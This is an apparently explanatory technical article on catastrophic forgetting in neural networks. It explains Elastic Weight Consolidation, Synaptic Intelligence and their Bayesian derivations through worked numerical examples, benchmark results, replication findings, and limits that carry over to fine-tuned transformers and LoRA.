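# Weight Penalties and Subnetwork Masks Against Catastrophic Forgetting, and Their Limits in Large Transformers

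## Forgetting in sequentially trained networks

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. It is the central obstacle in continual learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrives in stages. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), Zenke, Poole and Ganguli trained a small network on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The network learned to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on through five pairs, with ten passes through each pair's images and no return to earlier pairs. After the second pair, it separated 2s from 3s almost perfectly, but its accuracy on 0 against 1 had dropped substantially. By the end of the fifth pair, its accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance, or 50 per cent.

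A network that forgets an old task while learning a new one can learn both when their examples are mixed together, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. They also recount that its severity came as a surprise. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, but experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed drastic losses after only a little new training. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than forgetting in people.

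### Why training on B damages A

A network turns inputs into outputs through a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. Training needs a loss L(θ), a number that is high when the outputs are wrong, and gradient descent lowers it by repeated small steps:

θ ← θ − η∇L_B(θ)

Here η is the step size, and L_A and L_B are the losses on tasks A and B. The goal is for L_A + L_B to be low after training on A and then B. But only B's examples are available during the second stage, so the procedure can compute only L_B. The update therefore contains no term for A, and the weights that A depended on change according to B's gradient alone.

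To first order, one gradient step on B with learning rate η changes A's loss by −η(∇L_A · ∇L_B). If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and A's loss rises. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) bases its method on checking this sign. When training switches to B, however, ∇L_A is close to zero because training on A has just finished, so the first steps do little damage. After that, the damage comes mainly from the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the displacement from A's solution and H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss. This term grows with the square of the distance moved and depends strongly on direction. A's loss is nearly flat along some directions, so the weights can move far with little effect, but along others even a short move raises the loss sharply.

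Some models cannot avoid forgetting A. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) notes that a model with a convex loss ends training on B in the same place whatever it learned before, so it keeps any skill at A only because the tasks happen to overlap. Neural networks may retain more of A because their loss has many low regions. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) argues that a network with weights to spare probably has a solution to B close to its solution to A. However, L_B does not favour that solution over the others.

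Freezing the whole network after training on task A would completely prevent forgetting, but the network could not learn task B. Stability is how well a network keeps its performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity is how well it can learn a new one. Methods that increase stability often reduce plasticity.

### Three settings

The difficulty of the problem depends greatly on what information the network receives at test time. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings by the role of task identity, the label for the task an input belongs to. Suppose the network that has learned the five digit pairs in turn is shown a handwritten 2.

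In task-incremental learning, the network receives the image and a label saying that it comes from the second pair, so it only has to choose between 2 and 3. The designer can give each task its own output layer or even its own network. Separate networks have nothing to forget, so the real test in this setting is whether a shared network can beat a set of separate small ones.

In domain-incremental learning, the network is not told which pair of digits the image came from, but it answers the same question for every pair, whether the digit is even or odd. It can give the right answer, "even", without working out the pair.

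In class-incremental learning, the network must identify which of the ten digits an image shows, so it must in effect infer the task as well as the class. For example, it has to distinguish 2 from 1, although no stage of training presented those two digits together.

The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues measured the difference, using pairs of MNIST digits drawn at random for each run. Plain sequential training ended with an average accuracy of 84 per cent in the task-incremental setting, 60 per cent in the domain-incremental setting (where guessing gives 50) and 20 per cent in the class-incremental setting. A network that assigned every image to one of the last two digits it had learned would also score 20 per cent. The same network trained on all the digits at once reached between 98 and 100 per cent in every setting. A method's accuracy on MNIST therefore means little unless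 the setting is known.

### Measuring forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also introduced the usual way to record results. After training the network on each task, researchers test it on all T tasks and record the results in a table R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The figures below are invented.

| Accuracy (%) after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
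| Task 1 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
| Task 2 | 70 | 97 | 52 |
| Task 3 | 60 | 75 | 96 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (60 + 75 + 96) / 3 = 77 per cent. Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the network learned it, and averages the differences over the T − 1 earlier tasks. Here it is ((60 − 98) + (75 − 97)) / 2 = −30 points. A large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting. A positive value means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

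Neither number is enough alone. A second network might be so rigid after task 1 that it reaches only 70 per cent on task 2 and 63 on task 3, but loses nothing afterwards. Its final row would be 98, 70 and 63, with a backward transfer of zero. That row also averages 77, even though the first network is plastic but unstable and the second is stable but barely plastic. The difference shows in the diagonal of the table, which records accuracy on each task just after the network was trained on it. The diagonal's mean is 97 for the first network and 77 for the second.

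Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one network in sequence on 20 versions of MNIST, each with the digits rotated by a different fixed angle and with 1,000 training images. Longer training on each new task made the forgetting worse. Going from one pass over each task's images to five changed backward transfer from −8 to −40 points and lowered average accuracy from 53 to 43 per cent. Twenty tiny separate networks, one per task, forgot nothing but averaged only 56 per cent after one pass and 67 after five.

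### The standard small benchmarks

Most of the evidence on weight penalties and masks comes from a few image benchmarks. Split MNIST is the sequence of five digit pairs already described. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels, using one fixed random shuffle per task. Each task is therefore as hard as the original for a network that treats pixels as an unordered list. Researchers usually use it as a domain-incremental test with ten possible answers. If the network must also identify which of five shuffles was used, there are fifty possible answers.

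Split CIFAR-100 divides a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes into tasks, each containing a group of classes. The division varies between papers. Van de Ven and colleagues used ten tasks of ten classes, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used twenty tasks of five. Zenke and colleagues started with all of CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes, then added five tasks of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Scores from the three versions are not comparable, but all three are harder than the digits. In the 2022 comparison, plain sequential training ended at 61 per cent in the task-incremental setting, 18 per cent in the domain-incremental setting and 8 per cent in the class-incremental setting, compared with 79, 47 and 50 per cent for joint training.

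Permuted MNIST is still used, although Van de Ven and colleagues remark that it has gone out of favour as too artificial. *NeuMoSync* (2026), a proposal for keeping networks adaptable over long sequences of tasks, uses 50 permuted-MNIST tasks and a class-split CIFAR-100. The networks in such experiments are small. The one in the opening example has roughly 270,000 weights, and the CIFAR-100 network of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato has 1.1 million.

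### Penalties, separate parameters and replay

Some methods, including Elastic Weight Consolidation and Synaptic Intelligence, keep a single shared network and add a penalty to the new task's loss. The penalty grows as weights move away from their anchor, the values stored at the end of an earlier task, and it grows fastest for the weights that mattered most to that task. These methods need no old data, but they reduce forgetting without ruling it out, since the new task's loss can still outweigh the penalty and move any weight.

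Another family of methods gives each task its own parameters. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) keeps the network's weights fixed, so learning a new task cannot overwrite them. For each task it stores a mask, a list of zeros and ones that switches individual weights off or on. Winning SubNetworks also assigns each task a subnetwork, the part of the network that a mask leaves switched on, but it trains the weights too. The difficulty with these methods comes at test time, when the task identity must be supplied or inferred to select the right mask.

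Replay addresses the cause directly by restoring the missing loss term. It mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data and minimises the sum of the two losses, L_current + L_replay. The examples may be stored originals or the output of a generative model trained to imitate them. Replaying everything would amount to joint training, and the storage and computation required would grow with every task, which is why Kirkpatrick and colleagues dismissed replay as impractical for large numbers of tasks. Replaying far less can be enough, because keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it. In the class-incremental tests of van de Ven and colleagues, storing 100 images per class raised final accuracy from 20 to 89 per cent on split MNIST and from 8 to 38 per cent on split CIFAR-100. Generated images worked as well for the MNIST digits (90 per cent) but barely helped with the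 CIFAR-100 photographs (10 per cent), which are much harder to imitate.

### Transformers, fine-tuning and LoRA

Unlike the networks above, large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of d numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two main parts.

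The attention part moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's list into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives, and a fourth matrix processes the result. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. One matrix expands the list, typically to 4d numbers, a simple function sets the negative ones to zero, and another matrix shrinks the list back to d. Attention has 4d² weights per layer and the feed-forward part has 8d². GPT-3, a 2020 language model with d = 12,288 and 175 billion weights in total, therefore has about 1.8 billion weights per layer. Outside the stack, embedding matrices turn tokens into lists at the input and lists into next-token scores at the output.

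Training such a model has two stages. Pretraining adjusts all the weights to predict the next token across a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from those weights on a narrower dataset, such as questions paired with database queries. This is the A-then-B sequence again, with general text as task A, and the fine-tuning loss has no term for that task. Size alone does not remove the problem. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied forgetting in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They note that the usual remedy is replay, but that the original data are often unavailable.

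Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each adapted copy of GPT-3 is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper route. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is very small. For a square GPT-3 attention matrix and r = 4, the update has about 98,000 trainable parameters instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model's exact behaviour. By updating only the query and value matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

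LoRA can serve as a separate-parameter defence, since each task can have its own pair of matrices and subtracting BA restores W₀ exactly. If successive tasks share one pair, later updates can overwrite earlier ones, as they can with ordinary weights. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* that continual-learning research has largely moved from training small networks from scratch to adapting pretrained models, mostly with a separate module for each task, and that weight penalties have had little attention in this setting.

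## Elastic Weight Consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, a team at the AI company DeepMind, took the idea for Elastic Weight Consolidation from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way through later learning. When experimenters erased the enlarged connections, the mouse lost the skill. The artificial version likewise makes some weights harder to change than others. After training on task A, it gives each weight an importance score. During training on task B, each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a higher score. Training minimises

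L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here L_B is B's own loss, θ*_A,i is the anchor for weight i, F_i is the weight's importance score and λ is the penalty strength. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived this penalty from Bayes' rule. The derivation rests on several assumptions, and the method can fail wherever one of them is wrong.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

A classifier outputs a probability for each possible answer. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answers, −log p(D | θ) for a dataset D. With the loss read in this way, Bayes' rule turns training into a search for the most probable weights given the data:

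log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution we assign to the weights θ before observing any data, and the posterior, p(θ | D), is the updated distribution after observing the data D.

Now split D into A's data and B's data. The derivation assumes that anyone who knew the weights would learn nothing more about B's data from seeing A's. Bayes' rule then gives

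log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The posterior from task A replaces the prior. The first term is the negative of task B's loss, and the second contains all the information about the weights from A's data. The third term does not depend on θ, so training can ignore it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that term as log p(D_B), a harmless error that Huszár (2017) corrects in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. It should be log p(D_B | D_A), because the two tasks share one set of weights and A's data therefore change what one should expect of B's.

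The argument so far is exact. A learner that carried the full posterior from task to task would forget nothing, and the order of the tasks would not matter. But the posterior assigns a probability to every combination of weights, so nobody can compute it for a neural network of useful size.

Elastic Weight Consolidation therefore replaces it with a Gaussian, using Laplace's approximation, which Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, works through step by step. It assumes that training on A ended at a minimum of −log p(θ | D_A). The slope is zero there, so the first term of the Taylor series that varies with θ is quadratic:

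−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½(θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A) + constant

H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ*_A. Exponentiating the negative of this expression gives a Gaussian centered at θ*_A with covariance H⁻¹, narrow in directions where A's loss rises steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. Dropping the higher-order terms is a further assumption, safe only if B's solution lies close to A's. Huszár adds that, under some conditions, the approximation becomes exact with unlimited data, but that with limited data it tends to underestimate the posterior's uncertainty.

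H is also far too large to store. One of the small MNIST networks that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used has about 478,000 weights, so its H would have some 229 billion entries. They put the Fisher information in its place. For a single weight this is

F_i = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²], evaluated at θ*_A

The average runs over A's inputs x and over the possible answers y, weighted by the probabilities the network gives them. A squared slope can stand in for a curvature because the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Differentiating that sum once shows that the average of ∂ log p/∂θ_i is zero, and differentiating again gives

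E[(∂ log p/∂θ_i)²] = −E[∂² log p/∂θ_i²]

The right-hand side is the curvature of the loss, averaged over answers the network would give. It matches the curvature on the real labels if the network's probabilities match those labels, so Huszár makes near-perfect performance on task A a condition. H is then roughly N_A times F plus a contribution from the original prior, where N_A is the number of training examples for A.

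The substitution is practical because F needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes, and its diagonal entries are never negative, so the penalty cannot push a weight away from its anchor. F also gives sensible scores in simple cases. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so a first-layer weight attached to one of them always multiplies zero. Its gradient and score are therefore zero, and training on task B can change it freely. The 2016 paper does not explain how to compute F in practice, as *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) points out. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) objects that the version of F based on true labels barely counts the examples a network already fits well.

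F has as many entries as H, so the method keeps only F's diagonal, which has one entry per weight. Under this approximation, the damage from moving two weights together equals the sum of the damage from moving each alone. This may be false when the effect of changing one weight depends on the other.

The method drops the original prior, which would have put at least a weak penalty on every weight, including those with a Fisher score of zero. It also replaces N_A with an adjustable number, λ, which Huszár explains as a way to control the quality of the approximation when data are limited. The result is the loss at the start of this section.

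EWC trains the network on A, saves the final weights and computes F from A's data, which it can then discard. During training on B, the penalty adds λF_i(θ_i − θ*_A,i) to each weight's gradient. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples. Training on B requires storing three numbers per weight: the current value θ_i, the anchor θ*_A,i and the score F_i.

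### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, and training on A ends at (1, 1) with Fisher scores of 10 and 0.1. Let A's loss be exactly the quadratic that the derivation assumes:

L_A = ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]

L_B = ½[θ₁² + (θ₂ − 3)²]

Training on B without a penalty ends at B's optimum, (0, 3). B's loss there is zero, but A's is ½(10 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = 5.2, of which the first weight contributes 5.

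With the penalty and λ = 1, the solution is the point where the derivative of the total loss with respect to each weight is zero. For the first weight, θ₁ + 10(θ₁ − 1) = 0, which gives 10/11, or about 0.91. For the second, (θ₂ − 3) + 0.1(θ₂ − 1) = 0, which gives 3.1/1.1, or about 2.82. The first weight has hardly moved, and the second has gone most of the way to B's optimum.

A uniform penalty applies the same strength to both weights. A strength of 10 protects the first weight just as well, but it also holds the second near 1, which barely helps performance on task A and makes performance on task B much worse.

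| Training on B | Solution (θ₁, θ₂) | A's loss | B's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0, 3) | 5.20 | 0.00 | 5.20 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation, λ = 1 | (0.91, 2.82) | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Uniform penalty of 10 | (0.91, 1.18) | 0.04 | 2.07 | 2.11 |
| Best uniform penalty, 2.08 | (0.68, 1.65) | 0.55 | 1.14 | 1.69 |

Even when tuned to minimize the sum, the uniform penalty gives a sum more than twice as high as the Fisher scores do. No setting of the weights gives a sum below 0.64, because with λ = 1 the penalty is identical to A's loss and training on B becomes joint training on both tasks. This equivalence requires A's loss to be exactly quadratic with no interaction between the weights, and real networks satisfy neither condition.

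### Permuted MNIST and a replication

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each on three permuted-MNIST tasks in turn, with 20 passes over each task's images. Under plain gradient descent, accuracy on task A dropped when training on B began and kept dropping. A uniform penalty slowed this decline considerably but kept the network from learning B properly, much as in the two-weight example. Elastic Weight Consolidation kept accuracy high on the old tasks while the network learned the new ones.

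On a longer sequence of permutations, the team compared Elastic Weight Consolidation with dropout, which switches off random units during training and had been one of the better defences against forgetting. Earlier work of that kind had reached reasonable results on at most two permutations. The hidden layers now had 400 to 2,000 units, training made up to 100 passes per task, and the team tried 50 random combinations of settings in each experiment. As tasks were added, average error grew only modestly with Elastic Weight Consolidation, whereas dropout alone performed poorly. To give dropout its best chance, the team also stopped training early whenever error on held-out images from all the permutations so far kept rising, a rule that a learner with no access to old data could not apply.

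"Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks" also examines whether the network kept its tasks apart or shared weights between them. It measures the overlap between two tasks' Fisher scores, from 0 (entirely different weights) to 1 (the same weights in the same proportions), in a network with six hidden layers of 100 units. When the tasks differed only by a shuffle of an 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, they relied on similar weights at every depth. When the shuffle covered a 26-by-26 square, almost the whole image, the overlap was small in the early layers, but the layers near the output still served both tasks. This is as hoped, since the shuffle changed the pixels but not the ten possible answers. It also shows that the benchmark suits the method well, because tasks with very different inputs leave many early weights free, and tasks with the same answers can share the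 rest.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, repeated these experiments and added rotated digits, in a paper with the same title as the original. Their network also had two hidden layers of 400 units. Elastic Weight Consolidation again protected the first task better than plain training or a uniform penalty, but the network sometimes learned later tasks slightly less well.

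The penalty's advantage was narrower over ten tasks, with ten passes over each. On permuted digits, the penalty clearly helped the first task, but average performance over all the tasks was similar to plain training, which had forgotten relatively little. On digits rotated from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 10, the penalty improved both the first task and the average. In three-task runs, rotations of 0, 40 and 90 degrees caused more forgetting than permutations did, while rotations of 0, 10 and 20 degrees caused about as much.

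The replication did not reach the accuracy of the original. Loke and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning, architecture or computing budget, or possibly undisclosed training tricks, could explain the gap. Their use of batch normalisation may also have mattered. It rescales the network's activity using running averages of recent data, and a penalty on weights does not stop those averages from changing between tasks. For the three-task figure, they also trained the penalised network without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, but gave the other networks a momentum of 0.6. At the same learning rate, that setting makes sustained movement about two and a half times as fast, so some of the penalty's apparent benefit may have come from gentler training.

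They also had trouble with the early-stopping rule. Training could run for up to 100 passes per task, but the rule usually stopped it after about two, because the error it monitored rose from forgetting the old tasks rather than from overfitting. Very large values of λ sometimes made training diverge. This can happen because one gradient step on the penalty alone multiplies a weight's distance from its anchor by 1 − ηλF_i, where η is the learning rate, so the distance grows once ηλF_i exceeds 2. Their final runs used a λ of 10,000 or 20,000, against 400 in the original's experiments with Atari games. These values are not directly comparable, since the effect of λ depends on how each program scales the loss and the scores.

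### Ten Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried the method on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Their agents were Deep Q-Networks, which take a video game's screen image as input and estimate the future score that would follow each joystick action. Each experiment used ten Atari 2600 games, drawn from 19 that such a network can learn to play at human level when trained on one game alone. The network had three convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and roughly 6.6 million weights, about four times as many as the standard version.

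The agent played one game for a long stretch before switching to another. The order was random, and the agent returned to the same games several times. At each switch, the program computed Fisher scores from 100 small batches of recent experience. It added a penalty for a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it.

The agents had help besides the penalty. Every layer had separate biases and gains (numbers that shift and multiply each unit's output) for each game, so a small part of the network was never shared. A separate model of the screen's pixels inferred which game was on and selected the right set. The agent also kept a memory buffer for each game it had recognised and replayed recent experience from it while learning. These additions make the result a weaker test of the penalty alone, although the comparison agents differed in lacking the penalty. Agents also returned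 to earlier games and could relearn what they had lost, so an experiment that shows each game once is a harder test.

Performance was the sum of the scores on the ten games, where 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level or better, so the maximum was 10. The team averaged results over ten sets of games, with four random starts for each. Agents trained with the penalty learned to play several games, whereas without it the total stayed below 1 and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. Telling the agent which game it was playing, instead of leaving it to infer this, improved the total only modestly. The penalised agents still scored lower in total than ten separate networks, one for each game.

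To look for the cause, the team trained an agent on a single game and then compared how it played with three kinds of random noise added to its weights. The first disturbed all the weights equally. The second was larger for weights with low Fisher scores, imitating the changes that the penalty allows. The third was confined to directions in which the Fisher information predicts no change in the network's output.

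In every game the agent had learned, noise shaped by the Fisher scores did less damage than noise applied equally to all weights, so the scores carry information about which weights matter. But noise in the supposedly irrelevant directions, which should have been harmless, hurt play as much as the noise shaped by the scores. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the method was overconfident that certain weights were unimportant, and thought this was probably its chief limitation.

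An error of this kind matters because no penalty holds a weight with a score of zero in place. If the second weight in the earlier example had a true curvature of 2 but a score of 0, training on B would move it to 3 and add 4 to A's loss. Such an error can arise because the Fisher describes the network at a single point. If a hidden unit is inactive on all of A's inputs, its incoming weights have zero gradient and therefore zero scores, but a large enough change to those weights will activate the unit and alter the output. The team called the reliance on a single point a significant weakness and suggested networks that represent uncertainty in their weights as a possible remedy.

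### Three or more tasks

Training on a third task has to preserve what the network learned from both A and B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a separate penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights the network had after training on that task. They noted that the two penalties could also be merged into one, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself quadratic.

Huszár argues that penalising distance from both A's and B's solutions while training on a third task double-counts A. The weights learned on B already reflect A, because they were trained to fit B's data while staying close to A's solution. A separate penalty for moving away from A's solution counts A again, so the result favours the tasks learned earliest.

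The effect appears even with a single weight θ and three tasks, A, B and C, whose losses are ½θ², ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 4)². Every Fisher score is then 1, and joint training would settle at 2, the average of the three optima. With λ = 1, training on A ends at 0 and training on B ends at 1. Separate penalties anchored at 0 and 1 then bring the solution for C to (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or 1.67, which is too close to A's optimum because A has three times the influence of B. Merging the two penalties algebraically gives a single penalty centred at 0.5, which leads to the same solution.

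Huszár's correction applies Laplace's approximation again after each task, this time to everything learned so far. It produces a single penalty, anchored at the most recent solution and weighted by the sum of all the Fisher scores:

½ Σ_i (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i)(θ_i − θ*_B,i)²

In the example, the single penalty has strength 2 and is anchored at 1. The solution for C becomes (2 × 1 + 4)/3 = 2, which is where joint training would end. Storage no longer grows with the number of tasks, since the learner can add each new set of scores to a running total and discard the old anchor. For the MNIST network with 478,000 weights, separate penalties for ten earlier tasks would require storing about 9.6 million numbers, while the single penalty would require under a million.

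Separate penalties may still be useful if A's or B's dataset is expected to return, because the learner can then remove that task's penalty and recompute it. Huszár derives corrected centres for this case. In the example, B's centre moves from 1 to B's own optimum of 2, and this removes the double counting. Huszár also concedes that the bias might never show up in experiments, because a researcher who tunes λ for each task can offset it by giving later tasks a larger λ.

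Kirkpatrick and colleagues defended their original penalty on empirical grounds in a short 2018 reply. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, three of whom had been on the original team, raised a related doubt in *Progress & Compress* (2018). They adopted the single penalty because its computational requirements stay constant as tasks are added, but pointed out that Huszár had not tested it on a neural network. Once the anchor moves to the latest solution, nothing ties the weights to the solutions of older tasks, and their experiments showed that the network remembered those tasks less well. The running total is also an approximation. A's scores describe the loss around A's solution, so strictly the learner should recompute them at each new anchor, but that would take too much computation and require A's data.

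Huszár's algebra is right, and his penalty is perfect in the one-weight example because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network, however, the curvature changes as the weights move, and the quadratic approximation of A's loss is still most accurate at A's own solution. Extra pull toward that solution is a bias in the Bayesian sense, but it may happen to make up for protection lost through the other approximations.

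Schwarz and colleagues called their version online Elastic Weight Consolidation. It keeps one anchor and one set of scores, and after each task it updates the scores by

F*_new = γF*_old + F_task

Here γ is a number below 1, and the penalty for the next task uses γF*_new, so each task's scores shrink by a constant factor with every new task. With γ = 0.9, the scores from the first task count for about 35 per cent of their original value when the eleventh begins. Under a plain running total, the penalty on changing each weight can only grow, and a network of fixed size eventually has too little freedom left to learn anything new. The scores are deliberately shrunk so that the network gradually forgets old tasks and has room to learn new ones.

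They also normalised the Fisher scores to protect tasks more equally. An agent that nearly always picks the same action in a given situation tends to have large Fisher scores, because small changes in its weights greatly alter its output probabilities. The original penalty would therefore protect such a task more than others for no good reason.

In their system, the penalty also applies to only the second of two networks. The first learns each new task without restraint. The second then learns to imitate the first, while online Elastic Weight Consolidation protects what the second learned from earlier tasks. The penalty does not need task labels, only a signal that the task has changed, which a shift in simple statistics such as the rewards can often provide. It still requires a separate calculation at the end of each task, at a single setting of the weights.

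## Synaptic Intelligence

Elastic Weight Consolidation scores each weight once, at the end of training on a task. Synaptic Intelligence builds up its scores during training by recording how much each weight's movement lowers the loss. Zenke and colleagues took the idea from biology. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, is a complex chemical system whose history affects how easily it changes, whereas a weight in an artificial network is a single number. They therefore stored, alongside each weight, a past value and a running estimate of its contribution to the current task.

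When the task ends, the estimate becomes an importance score, Ω_i, and training on the next task, B, minimises

L_B(θ) + c Σ_i Ω_i (θ̃_i − θ_i)²

Here θ̃_i is the anchor and c is the penalty strength. The penalty is quadratic, as in Elastic Weight Consolidation, but Synaptic Intelligence computes the importance of each parameter differently.

### Dividing up the fall in loss

If one training step changes each weight i by a small amount δ_i, the loss changes, to first order, by Σ_i g_i δ_i, where g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. Each weight's share of the change is therefore g_i δ_i. For example, a weight with a slope of −2 that increases by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02.

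Adding up these shares over the whole of training, with very small steps, gives

L(start) − L(end) = Σ_i ω_i, where ω_i = −∫ g_i(t) θ′_i(t) dt

and θ′_i(t) is the speed at which weight i moves at time t. The minus sign makes ω_i positive for a weight whose movement lowered the loss. In practice the program keeps a running sum and subtracts g_i times the weight's change from ω_i at each step with the opposite sign convention built in: a step that lowers the loss makes ω_i larger.

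The total depends only on where training started and ended, but the individual shares also depend on the path between those points. Suppose the loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)² and training moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which lowers the loss by 2. If θ₁ moves first, its share is 1.5 and θ₂'s is 0.5. If θ₂ moves first, the shares swap, and if the two weights move together, each gets 1.

Under plain gradient descent, each step changes the weight by −ηg_i and so adds ηg_i² to ω_i. Zenke and Laborieux (2024) point out in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* that the score then requires only the squares of the weight's own updates. A biological synapse could plausibly keep a running sum of these squares, but Zenke and Laborieux find it hard to see how one could compute the Fisher information.

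### From shares to a penalty

A large ω_i does not by itself make a weight sensitive. Suppose two weights each lowered the loss by 1, the first by moving 0.1 and the second by moving 10. Pushing the first back by 0.1 would undo its whole contribution, while the second could probably move that far with little effect. The method therefore divides by the squared distance:

Ω_i = ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ)

Δ_i is the weight's net movement during the task, and ξ is a small damping term that keeps the score finite when a weight has barely moved. Without damping, the two weights in the example score 100 and 0.01.

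Ω_i divides by the square of Δ_i because the penalty is quadratic. At c = 1 and with no damping, returning a weight to its starting point adds a penalty of Ω_i Δ_i² = ω_i, which is exactly how much the weight's movement lowered the loss. Zenke and colleagues describe the penalty as a surrogate for the old loss, a quadratic with the same minimum and the same total decrease over the same distance. These conditions determine the quadratic completely.

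With more than two tasks, the learner adds up the scores from all earlier tasks and anchors the penalty at the most recent weights, as in Huszár's single penalty for Elastic Weight Consolidation. Zenke and colleagues' surrogate argument covers only two tasks, so the evidence that the method works on longer sequences comes from experiments.

### The procedure

For each weight, the learner stores the anchor θ̃_i, the running sum ω_i and the accumulated score Ω_i.

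1. Before the first task, set ω_i and Ω_i to zero and save the initial weight as θ̃_i.
2. At each training step, compute the gradient g_i of the current task's loss, leaving out the penalty. Update the weights using the task loss plus the penalty, which is zero during the first task. Then add −g_i times the weight's change to ω_i.
3. When the task ends, compute Δ_i = θ_i − θ̃_i and add ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ) to Ω_i.
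4. Save the current weight as the new θ̃_i, reset ω_i to zero and start the next task. Ω_i carries over.

During a task, then, ω_i changes at every step while Ω_i and θ̃_i stay fixed.

The 2017 paper leaves out how to handle negative importance scores. From the second task on, the penalty can move a weight in a direction that raises the current task's loss, which makes ω_i negative. A negative Ω_i would reward the weight for moving away from its anchor. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, had to replace negative scores with zero to reproduce the published results, and found a similar operation in the original code, applied to the accumulated total. Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, also set negative values to zero. They computed ω_i from the step the optimiser would have taken without the penalty,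 but this made no noticeable difference.

### A quadratic loss

The method is exact for a single weight with a quadratic loss, L_A = ½h(θ − θ*)², where h is the curvature. If training starts at a distance d from θ* and descends smoothly to it, the fall in loss is ω = ½hd². Dividing by d², with no damping, gives Ω = h/2. At c = 1 the penalty is then

Ω(θ − θ*)² = ½h(θ − θ*)²

which is A's loss itself. The starting point and the learning rate have both cancelled out.

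Equation 13 in the paper by Zenke and colleagues gives d²h for this case, mistakenly omitting the ½. Their equation 11 reduces for one weight to d² × h²/(h + h), or ½hd². The mistake does not affect the algorithm, which computes ω from gradients, but taken literally, the equation would make Ω equal to h and the penalty at c = 1 twice as large as A's loss.

The same result holds for many weights if they do not interact, meaning that H, the matrix of second derivatives, is diagonal. The earlier two-weight example had curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and a minimum at (1, 1). If training on A starts at (3, 0), the weights' contributions are 20 and 0.05, and their scores are 5 and 0.05. The penalty at c = 1 again equals A's loss, so training on B ends at (0.91, 2.82), as it did with Elastic Weight Consolidation.

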